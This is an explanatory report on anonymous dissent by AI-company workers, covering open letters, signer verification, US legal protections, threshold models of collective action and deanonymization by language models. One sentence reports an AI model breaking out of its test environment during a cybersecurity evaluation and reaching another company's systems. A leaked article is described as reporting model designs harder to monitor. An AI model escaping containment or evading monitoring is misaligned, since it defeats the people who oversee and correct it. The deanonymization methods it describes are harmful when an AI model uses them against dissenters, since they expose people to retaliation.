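# Anonymous dissent by AI employees and contributors, and the risks of publicly opposing a government

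## What does it mean to dissent anonymously in AI development?

Anonymous dissent in AI development means objecting, without giving one's name, to what an AI company or a government does with artificial intelligence. The dissenters build, test or study advanced AI systems, whether as employees of large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind or as contractors, outside testers, academics or officials. Most of the prominent cases have occurred in the United States since 2024. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter opposing military use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. About half signed anonymously, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

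Outsiders have reason to want AI employees and contractors to speak. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) argues that these insiders will probably notice many of the risks of advanced AI before regulators or the public can. Older industries show the same pattern. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases, which ran from 1978 to 2020, and found that at least 90% were insiders. But insiders' livelihoods depend on the organisation under criticism.

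### Dissent, whistleblowing and leaking

Dissent is open disagreement with a decision or policy, though the person who disagrees may stay anonymous. In November 2025, more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees published a letter to their chief executive, Andy Jassy, warning that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*). A warning like that is a judgement about where a policy leads, so people can make it without relying on confidential documents or accusing anyone of breaking a law.

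Workplace researchers classify dissent by its audience. The National Communication Association's *It gave everybody a voice* describes three forms: articulated dissent, expressed to someone in the organisation who can fix the problem; latent dissent, expressed to fellow workers; and displaced dissent, expressed to people outside, such as friends and family. The Amazon letter fits this scheme awkwardly because its writers addressed the person best placed to change the policy, but did so publicly.

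Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) base a hypothetical case on a real event from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the hypothetical, an employee sees the risk beforehand and tells a government body. This would be whistleblowing, because the employee reported a specific danger to a recipient with some power over it. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether US law would have protected the employee. Lawyers use the term "protected disclosure" only for a disclosure that a statute shields from punishment, so a true and important warning may not qualify even if it reaches the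 right recipient.

Leaking is releasing information without authorisation. In autumn 2026 The Information, a technology news site, ran an article about supposed new model designs at OpenAI that would be harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, attributed the article to a leak. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source and said the article had undermined their own work. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, while the three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety.

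People dispute the labels "leaker" and "whistleblower". The Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers, describes a leaker as an anonymous source who gives out unauthorised and often sensitive information about an organisation's inner workings. It describes a whistleblower as a worker who reveals serious wrongdoing, mismanagement, waste or other abuse of public trust. In Veeneman's *Leaking vs. Whistleblowing*, the group's education director, Dana Gold, complains that calling a whistleblower a leaker is a way to discredit both the person and the information. Company executives, by contrast, fear that staff will release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing", according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

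A disclosure can be both a leak and whistleblowing, and part of the dispute comes from treating the two as mutually exclusive. A disclosure is a leak if the speaker had no permission to make it. Whether it is also whistleblowing depends on what the speaker revealed and to whom. Anonymity doesn't determine which term applies. Mark Felt, the FBI official who secretly guided the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, hid his identity for decades, and Veeneman still counts him as a whistleblower.

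### Anonymous and confidential speech

People use "anonymous" for two different situations. A statement is strictly anonymous when nobody who receives or publishes it knows, or keeps a record of, who made it. It is confidential when the recipient knows who the speaker is and promises not to tell others. The journalist Ariella Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that two Google DeepMind employees in London spoke to her "anonymously" about their union campaign. If she knew who they were, as a journalist who interviews employees normally does, they spoke confidentially, and their safety depended on her keeping their identities secret.

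Whether dissenters withhold their names or give them in confidence affects what happens to the message. The US Office of Special Counsel, which takes disclosures from federal employees, refers an anonymous disclosure to the inspector general of the relevant agency and does nothing more with it, according to its *Confidentiality & Anonymity When Filing a Disclosure Claim*. If employees give their names, the office keeps them from everyone outside it, though it may reveal them without consent in rare cases of imminent danger to the public or an imminent crime.

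Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* records the usual objections that anonymous reports tend to lack detail and that an organisation cannot easily protect someone it cannot identify. The anti-corruption group holds that people who report anonymously should get full protection if their identity is later revealed against their will. However, Gold explains in *Anonymity* that a worker who claims retaliation must show that the employer knew about the whistleblowing. Workers may therefore be worst off when their employer guesses that they made the report and acts on the guess, but they have no way to prove it.

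Someone who speaks in confidence can be identified even if the promise of confidentiality is kept. Richter and Kusner describe an employee who reports a concern in confidence to an independent auditor. Soon afterwards, the auditor investigates the company. Managers never see the report, but they see the investigation, and if only a few people had access to the facts behind it, managers can work out who probably spoke. The anonymity set is the group of people who could be the unnamed speaker, given what is known. It may contain thousands of people for a general complaint about company policy, but only five for a warning about one unreleased model's test results.

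### Who listens and who speaks

A person with a concern can take it to a manager, a board, a regulator, a legislator, an outside researcher, a journalist or the public. AI workers have used most of these options. Korbak and his two colleagues wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In April 2025, more than 30 experts, including former OpenAI employees, wrote to California's attorney general to oppose the company's move away from nonprofit control (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Workers have also addressed the courts. Google and OpenAI employees signed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic in its legal fight over military uses of AI (Fortune, 2026). But the law protects disclosures of classified information to few recipients beyond Congress and an agency's inspector general.

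The share of whistleblowers who report internally first is less certain than advocates sometimes suggest. Gold, drawing on a survey of US business employees, writes that more than 95% first try to solve the problem internally. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, only half did, and the share who went to an outside party rose from 50% at the first report to over 80% at the last. Much of the gap is probably because Beri and Baker chose from lists of famous cases, which leave out complaints that a supervisor quietly resolved. Both sources support a general move from internal to external reporting. This matters for anonymity because someone who has already complained to a manager has given the company a person to suspect when the story appears in the press.

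The speakers differ in what they can lose, and in who can take it from them.

**Laboratory employees** depend on a salary and usually on equity, meaning shares or rights to shares that the company grants in instalments over several years. Employees who leave early normally forfeit the instalments that have not yet "vested", or become their own, and they may also lose vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Some foreign employees also depend on their job for their immigration status. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B, the common visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

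**Contractors** do much of the same work as employees but have less job security, because the company can decline to renew a contract without dismissing anyone. A central question in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors at all.

**Outside evaluators**, the independent groups that test models for dangerous abilities, may not be employed by an AI company but still have strong reasons to stay on good terms with it. The company decides who can see its unreleased models and internal records, and an evaluator without that access has little to evaluate. In their letter after being dismissed, Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI might use the affair to end or narrow its work with METR, one such group.

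Academics may need a government grant, a company's computing credits or access to its models, and sometimes all of these for a single project. Co-authors of a joint report may work for a university, a laboratory and a government institute. Because all their names appear on the report, a sentence that one of them could safely publish alone may put a colleague at risk.

**Government staff** work for the state. Many also need a security clearance, the state's permission to see secret information, to keep their jobs. Some employees of private AI companies also need clearances for defence work, which gives the government direct leverage over people it does not employ.

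### Two possible punishers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government, but not private companies, from restricting freedom of speech. Many people think it also applies to private companies, and they can lose their jobs by acting on that mistake.

The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). Two film producers had made a film critical of the private nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public access television channels. The nonprofit showed the film but, after a further dispute, suspended them from its services, and they sued for violation of their free speech rights. The majority held that the nonprofit was not a state actor, even though New York City had chosen it to run the channels and New York State regulated it heavily. A private body counts as a state actor in only a few circumstances, such as when it performs a function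 that traditionally only government has performed, and the Court has found very few such functions. By the same reasoning, an AI company with a Pentagon contract remains a private employer. If officials pressed the company into silencing a worker, the worker could argue that the state had acted through it, but that case is more complicated to make.

Suppose a Google engineer publicly condemns the Defense Department's plans for AI. Both the department and Google may want to punish the engineer, and different laws apply to each. The engineer can invoke the First Amendment if the department retaliates. But the Constitution offers no protection if Google retaliates, perhaps to keep its government business, so the engineer must find a statute or contract term that forbids what the company did.

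By contrast, a government scientist who says the same thing has a limited constitutional claim against their employer, because the First Amendment applies to public employers, as Freedom Forum's *Congress Shall Make No Law* explains. Courts weigh the speech against the agency's need to function, and they give no First Amendment protection to statements that officials make as part of their duties. Whistleblower laws also tend to protect public employees better than private ones, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, although private companies build most of the leading models.

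At-will employment is the default rule in every US state except Montana. It allows a private employer to dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids, or for no stated reason, and allows the worker to quit at any time. If a dismissed critic sues, the court will usually decide whether a law or a promise in the employment contract ruled out the employer's actual reason, rather than whether the firing was fair.

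Contracts can restrict speech further, through two kinds of terms that people often confuse. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing specified confidential information, such as a training method or the results of an unpublished safety test. Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to keep such information from competitors. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. A former employee bound only by an NDA may call the company's leaders reckless as long as they disclose no confidential information, but under a non-disparagement clause, stating that opinion may itself be a breach.

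In practice, a broad NDA can have nearly the same effect, because a safety criticism is easy to dismiss when the critic can't share the evidence. The current and former AI company employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 objected to both kinds of restriction. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London employees over legally binding limits on what they may say. Some statutes override such contracts when employees report to the authorities.

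The table sets out how these rules combine in the United States.

| Speaker | Target of the criticism | Possible punisher | Source of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory employee | Own employer | Employer | Whistleblower statutes, where the disclosure qualifies; contract terms |
| Laboratory employee | Government | Employer | Employment statutes and contract terms |
| Laboratory employee | Government | Government | First Amendment |
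| Contractor or outside evaluator | AI company | The company, by ending the contract or the access | Contract terms; some whistleblower statutes |
| Academic | Government | Government funder, or the university | First Amendment against the government and a public university; contract terms at a private one |
| Government employee | Own agency | The agency | Federal whistleblower law; First Amendment, within limits |

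## Why do people in AI withhold their names?

In four prominent statements published between June 2024 and July 2026, workers at AI companies could choose whether to sign by name. About a quarter to a half of the signers withheld their names.

| Statement | Date | What the signers wanted | Signers | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn about Advanced AI | June 2024 | Freedom for AI staff to raise concerns about risk without punishment | 13 | 6 (46%) |
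| ICEout.tech letter | January 2026 | Technology executives to oppose immigration raids and cancel contracts with the agency behind them | Over 450 at one count | About 180 (40%) |
| We Will Not Be Divided | February to March 2026 | Google and OpenAI to refuse certain military uses of their models | About 225 at first, later nearly 1,000 | Roughly half, when the total was just over 450 |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | US support for international tools to slow AI development if necessary | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,324 | 267 of the first 1,134 (24%) |

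### Who signed, and who gave a name

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the oldest of the statements and the one with the fewest signers, on 4 June 2024. It asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and would not take away critics' vested economic benefits, such as equity. They would create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff speak openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Finally, they would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

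All six unnamed signers were from OpenAI. None of the four current OpenAI employees gave a name, but five of the seven former ones did. Eleven people are too few to prove much, but the split is consistent with people mainly protecting a current job. The two former employees who stayed unnamed were presumably protecting something else.

The ICEout.tech letter on immigration enforcement put employees of AI companies in open opposition to a federal agency. Border Patrol agents had just shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse, in Minneapolis. The signers wanted their chief executives to call the White House and demand that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) leave US cities, to cancel their companies' contracts with ICE, and to publicly condemn its violence. TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* (2026) counted more than 450 signers from companies including Google, Meta,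 Amazon and OpenAI. About 270 gave their names, and the rest gave only a job title or employer.

A month later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it dropped some limits on classified uses of its models. The label would shut the company out of military procurement. Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200 on 27 February. Engadget then counted over 450, almost 400 from Google, and found that roughly half had given their names. Fortune reported nearly 900 signers on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported close to 1,000. The proportion who gave their names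 may be different in these later totals.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The public list had 867 named and 267 unnamed signers that day, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The "named" group includes several people who gave only one name, as well as "Roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee who said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

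The share of unnamed signers on that list varied by company: 18% at OpenAI (58 of 330), 18% at Meta (11 of 62), 24% at Anthropic (128 of 533) and 35% at Google (67 of 191). In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues later put the number of OpenAI signers at 394. They did not say how many were named, but if the July proportion held, about 70 were unnamed.

Approval from company leaders does not explain these differences well. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, yet Anthropic employees were more likely to withhold their names than Meta employees. The demand itself may matter more. Most signers of the February letter at Engadget's count came from Google, so the fairest comparison is with Google's signers in July. About half of the February signers withheld their names, compared with about a third of Google's July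 signers. The February signers were resisting the Pentagon during live contract talks, whereas the July signers were asking the government to do something.

### The reasons people give

Unnamed signers are hard to ask about their motives, so most of the evidence comes from organisers, workers in related disputes and research on similar questions. Unnamed signers left five of the 70 comments on "Pacing the Frontier", and none of them explained why they had withheld their names. Their comments were no more extreme than those of named signers. An unnamed Anthropic employee wrote that society's lack of preparation for AI "terrifies me", while Leo Gao of OpenAI, under his own name, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

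Fear of losing their jobs is the reason with the most direct support. Anne Diemer, the human resources consultant who organised the ICEout.tech letter, said that people who signed anonymously were afraid of the next round of layoffs and needed their health insurance, which Americans commonly get through an employer. Her account is secondhand, but she had dealt with the signers. The same fear appeared before the current AI boom. In 2019, Microsoft employees who wrote a letter against a contract between ICE and GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation (Fortune, 2019). Some signers of "A Right to Warn" also said they feared "various forms of retaliation", citing earlier cases in the industry.

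Punishment can stop short of dismissal. *Call on AI Companies*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports concerned insiders, quotes an insider who expected that using official reporting channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, has said that such quotations are rephrased, so the wording may not be the insider's own. The insider was also talking about internal reports, which a company can handle quietly. A public letter might provoke a different reaction.

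Researchers in Manchester heard something similar when they interviewed AI and software engineers outside the leading laboratories, in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, said her interviewees worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally". Interviews like these can show that the fear exists and how people describe it, but not how common it is.

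Money matters too, although the evidence is less direct. "A Right to Warn" asks companies to leave critics' vested benefits alone, which suggests that its signers thought those benefits were at risk. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, took his concerns to the company's board and lost his place in the testing programme. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with Koch on Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, he said that he had it relatively easy because his income did not depend on the work and he had no equity at stake. He thought the choice would be harder for an employee who had just been promised a large bonus.

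### The reasons others infer

Several other motives are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. The clearest example is visas. Workers whose right to stay in the country depends on their job have an obvious reason to withhold their names, but neither Diemer nor the insiders AIWI quotes mention visas. Christian Ryan of Anthropic described himself as a foreign national in his comment on "Pacing the Frontier" and signed by name, though he may not depend on a US visa.

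Fear of harassment is another reason. Vie McCoy of OpenAI expected the petition to upset "accelerationist followers", meaning people online who want AI to develop faster, but signed by name anyway. That worry was about disapproval, which is milder than a fear of threats or abuse.

Employees may also worry about drawing the government's anger towards their team or company. In February, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI while threatening Anthropic, so a Google engineer could reasonably think that a visible list of objectors would make Google the next target. No signer has publicly given this as a reason for staying unnamed. Some people who did give their names may have had a related concern. Stephanie Chan of Google noted that she was signing "Pacing the Frontier" in a personal capacity, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta added that he did not speak for the company.

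Surveys have not yet settled which motives matter most. AIWI surveyed employees of leading AI companies in 2025, sending a separate link for each company through its own network and later adding a public call for responses. It collected no names or contact details. Koch reported these results:

- About half of respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
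- Over 90% did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.
- Some 55% did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have.

People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues are, so the wider workforce may know even less about these policies. The survey measured awareness and trust, so it is only indirect evidence about anonymity. The first result does suggest a motive that has little to do with punishment. Someone who shares a concern but doubts their own judgement may be willing to be counted among those who hold it without wanting to defend the claim in public.

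In a newer survey, AIWI and Coventry University are asking employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up. The core questions take about five minutes and are all optional, and respondents need not say where they work. To screen out impostors, the researchers include small questions that only an employee of these companies should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report.

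### Waiting for others to go first

Someone who is afraid to sign a letter alone might happily sign it as number 400, so the decision may also depend on knowing whether others will sign. The February letter described a similar problem among rival companies. It accused the government of playing them off against each other, and said the tactic could succeed only if "none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). Employees of a single company are in much the same position.

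Part of the problem is preference falsification, which the economist Timur Kuran defined in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) as misrepresenting what one really wants because of perceived social pressure. If enough people do it, everyone underestimates how many others agree with them. Many employees at a company could object to a contract while each believes that hardly anyone else does.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how much can depend on the order in which people act. In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), he gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1,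 the first person would riot alone. An observer would conclude that the first crowd was furious and the second calm, even though they differ only in one person's threshold.

The same reasoning applies to a letter. Suppose that all 100 employees of a company privately agree with it, and that their thresholds for signing by name are as follows:

- 3 will sign whatever anyone else does.
- 7 will sign once 5 people have.
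- 20 will sign once 10 people have.
- 30 will sign once 30 people have.
- 40 will sign once 80 people have.

If the letter requires names, only 3 people sign, because the next group won't sign until 5 others have. Management then sees 3% support, even though everyone agrees with the letter.

Suppose the organisers also accept unnamed signatures, check that each comes from a real employee, and publish the total. Twelve of the 40 most cautious employees are willing to sign on those terms straight away.

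| Step | Who joins | Named | Unnamed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 3 who need no company, and 12 unnamed | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | The 27 who were waiting for 5 or 10 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 3 | The 30 who were waiting for 30 | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| 4 | Nobody, because the rest are waiting for 80 | 60 | 12 | 72 |

The unnamed option adds 12 unnamed signatures, which lead another 57 people to sign with their names. As in Granovetter's riot, the result can depend on one person. With two unnamed signers instead of 12, the letter still grows from 5 signatures to 62, but with only one it stops at 4.

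Verification matters because colleagues may discount unnamed signatures, some of which could be duplicates or fakes. If they give each one a tenth of the weight of a named signature, the 12 unnamed signatures count as 1.2, the total is 4.2, and nobody else joins. In this example, the cascade starts only if an unnamed signature carries at least a sixth of the weight of a named one.

The model assumes that people are waiting for evidence of agreement, but some may be waiting for protection. An employer can easily punish 3 named critics but cannot punish 300 without seriously harming itself. Unnamed signers do not make the named ones safer, because the employer can still see exactly whom to punish. If the 97 who hesitate count only names, the 12 unnamed signatures will not persuade them to sign. Anonymity could even do harm if people who would otherwise have signed by name take the safer option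 and leave the remaining named signers more exposed.

Some people would also rather let others take the risk, however many sign, and some disagree with the letter entirely. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count in which the early signers of "Pacing the Frontier" from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made up about 4% of the staff LinkedIn listed for those companies. The rest must include people who were afraid, people who disagreed and people who had never seen the letter, but the count doesn't show how many belong to each group.

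The February letter grew from about 225 signers to nearly 1,000 in a few weeks, which is consistent with a cascade but also with news coverage bringing the letter to more people's attention. The split between named and unnamed signers at several dates would be a better test than total growth. In the worked example, the unnamed share falls from 80% to 17% as the letter grows, because early unnamed signatures draw in later named ones. A share that stayed at half throughout would suggest that the unnamed signatures did little to bring out names.

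John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed "Pacing the Frontier" because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. An opinion is common knowledge when everyone holds it, everyone knows that the others hold it, and everyone knows that this is known. Jeff Klingner, a Google software engineer who also signed, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different companies, and in both the United States and China, can see that the others also want to slow down.

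### Why some people sign by name

Alex Irpan, a Google researcher, was one of the employees who put their names to the court brief supporting Anthropic. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, he wrote that he knew signing could affect his career or later opportunities, though he did not expect much effect on either. He generally likes to build up career capital, meaning the reputation and connections that give a person choices. "But if you never spend it on things you believe in, what's the point?" he asked. He also signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name.

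Irpan's reasoning depends on having career capital to use, and the most visible speakers tend to have plenty. After Pretti's death, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah condemned the killing under their own names, while many ICEout.tech signers worried about health insurance. The first names on "Pacing the Frontier" include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, along with Anthropic's chief executive. They were safer than most signers. Their names also added more credibility, because a reader can judge what OpenAI's chief scientist probably knows about the pace of AI research, while "Anonymous, OpenAI" could be anyone from a senior researcher to a recruiter.

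When senior people sign by name, junior colleagues also see that signing is acceptable. The day after the petition appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI employee who signed by name that week was therefore hardly defying him.

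Mild wording brought in more names. thezvi praised the organisers for asking only for preparation and avoiding words such as "pause" and "shutdown", so that people who disagreed about the danger could still sign. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he believed an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". The mild wording also weakened the message. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, complained that the statement was still "softpedaling" the danger. Organisers who want a blunter letter may have to accept fewer names or more anonymous signers.

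Some people who sign by name still find jobs in the industry later. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024 as former OpenAI employees, and the 2026 petition lists both names with Anthropic as the employer. But working for a competitor that welcomes critics of OpenAI is easier than staying at OpenAI, and a list of current AI employees would not include people who struggled to find work after signing.

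A signer also cannot take their name back if the mood at the company changes. Korbak, Wang and Balesni signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" by name in July 2026, when, by their account, OpenAI staff could disagree openly. OpenAI dismissed them that autumn for disputed reasons, and there is no evidence that the petition played a part. They later wrote that the way the company handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Hundreds of those colleagues had already signed the same petition publicly.

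## How are anonymous signers verified, and how can they be identified?

Unnamed signatures are persuasive only if readers believe they came from real employees. Named lists are easier to trust, because readers can look people up and anyone whose name appears without permission can object. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes open letters about AI, marks a named signature as verified if its staff have been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly declared their support. Readers of an unnamed list can't rely on either check, because they can't see whom the organisers contacted.

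Organisers of an anonymous letter therefore have to check signers on the readers' behalf, and in doing so they learn what the signers want to hide. Journalists have the same problem with sources. Trapp explains in *Selfhood in the Shadows* that a journalist needs to know enough about a whistleblower to believe them, but might later be subpoenaed for the whistleblower's identity. Unnamed signers who have passed such a check are confidential rather than anonymous until every record of the check is gone.

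### How "We Will Not Be Divided" checked its signers

The organisers of the February 2026 letter did not work for Google or OpenAI, and told Engadget that they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They described their procedure on the letter's website:

1. Signers proved where they worked by using a work email address, filling in a Google Form or sending a photo of their company badge.
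2. One organiser reviewed the proof.
3. For signers who wanted anonymity, the organisers deleted the name and email address within 24 hours.
4. The public list described each of these people only as a verified employee of Google or of OpenAI.

The organisers also kept a public log of their mistakes, which recorded one false signer and two duplicate signatures. Three errors among the nearly 1,000 signatures that TechRadar reported would be a rate of about 0.3%, but the log could include only mistakes that someone noticed. Once the organisers had deleted a signer's name and address, they could not check new signatures against them, so the same person could sign again undetected. They also could not recheck that signer's proof if they later had doubts about it.

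The organisers could have kept a scrambled version of each address, known as a hash. The same address always produces the same hash, so duplicates would show up. But anyone with the hashes and the company's staff directory could hash every address in the directory and find the matches within moments. Adding a secret key to the calculation would prevent this, but only as long as the organisers kept the key secret.

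Deletion also covers only the copies that the organisers control. Each step can leave traces with someone else.

| Step | What may remain | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a work email address | Sender, recipient and time, and perhaps the whole message | The employer; the organisers' email service |
| Filling in a Google Form | The response, and the account that submitted it | Google |
| Sending a badge photo | The original image and any automatic backup | The signer's phone and cloud storage; the service that carried the photo |
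| Visiting the letter's website | Internet address and time of the visit | The website's host; the employer, if the signer used its network |
| Review | The memory of a name or face | The organiser |

Work email is the riskiest of the three proofs. An employer can read its staff's company accounts, as Trapp notes, so a confirmation message may reveal what the signer was doing. The form posed a different problem because most of the letter's signers worked for Google, which also ran the service that collected their proof. They had to trust Google not to search those records, though it is not known to have done so.

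A badge photo sent from a personal phone over a home connection avoids the employer's systems. But it usually shows a name and a face, and it may stay on the phone, which matters at a company like OpenAI that has inspected phones. Using a single reviewer limits who knows the names, but that person can't be made to forget them. A government may also be able to subpoena the companies that hold the other traces.

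### How a few details identify a signer

Deleting every verification record doesn't protect a signer's anonymity if the published description fits only one person, even at a hypothetical laboratory with 4,000 employees.

| What the list reveals about an unnamed signer | Employees who fit |
|---|---|
| Works at the laboratory | 4,000 |
| Is a research engineer | 600 |
| Is a research engineer on the biological risk team | 12 |
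| Is a research engineer on that team with three to four years of service | 2 |

Hundreds of people at the laboratory might share any one of the broader details, such as the length of service, but the combination fits only two engineers (an anonymity set of two). If one of them signed the same letter by name, the unnamed signer must be the other. Even without that clue, a manager might suspect one more than the other, for example because that engineer had raised the same complaint in a meeting.

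About a dozen yes-or-no facts would be enough to single out one person among 4,000, if each fact were true of half the people who remained. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known earlier finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that the combination of postcode, date of birth and gender is unique for 87% of people in the United States.

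Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group behind the Amazon letter of November 2025, later listed 1,235 unnamed signers by job title and, in many cases, by part of the company. Some entries reveal much more than others. Dozens read only "SDE II", a common grade of software engineer, which reveals almost nothing at a company of Amazon's size. Others combine an unusual job with a small unit. One warehouse worker's entry gives a job grade, a site and years of service there, which a local manager could probably match to a handful of people at most. These details also made the list more convincing, because readers could see that it included principal engineers and directors as well as warehouse staff and drivers. "We Will Not Be Divided" gave readers less information about its unnamed signers, but each of them could have been any Google or OpenAI employee who had not signed by name.

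### Identification from scattered personal details

Some dissenters write more than a job title. A few unnamed signers of "Pacing the Frontier" added comments, and an employee might publish a whole essay under a pseudonym. Investigators have long been able to collect identifying clues from such writing, such as a former city, a hobby or a complaint about a particular conference. This took hours for each person, so few people were worth the trouble until language models greatly reduced the effort.

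*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how far Reddit users' posts narrow down who they could be. The researchers used a system of language models to infer personal attributes from each user's posts, then counted how many people on LinkedIn matched those attributes. The system inferred more attributes as it read more posts, and left far fewer matches than simpler tools did.

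Lermen and colleagues then tested whether a language model with web search could identify people from summaries of their posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The model identified 226 of them correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and gave no answer for almost all the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

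In a larger test, the researchers worked in the opposite direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Language models summarised the profiles, shortlisted similar ones and compared the best candidates. When set to answer only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, the system found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

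People who link their accounts to their real names are probably less careful than a worried employee, so the success rates for dissenters may be lower. The team's interview test is closer to the situation of someone who expects protection. Anthropic had published conversations with 125 scientists about their use of AI after removing some identifying information. The researchers chose 33 who had talked about their past research. The model gave names for 11 of them, and the team judged that nine were right, though it could not confirm them all.

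Verification can make anonymous signers easier to identify. A search for the writer of a pseudonymous post may fail because the writer isn't among the candidates. But if a letter's signers have been verified as employees, the employer knows that every unnamed signer is in the staff directory. A large directory offers only modest protection. When Lermen and colleagues allowed one in ten of their system's answers to be wrong, it identified 68% of accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

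### Identification from a single text

A person who avoids every biographical detail still has habits of spelling, phrasing and argument that may identify them. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, 125 words of her unpublished writing, and it named her as the most likely author. She writes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that a friend got the same result on his own computer. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Piper has published a great deal, so her case doesn't show what would happen to someone less well known.

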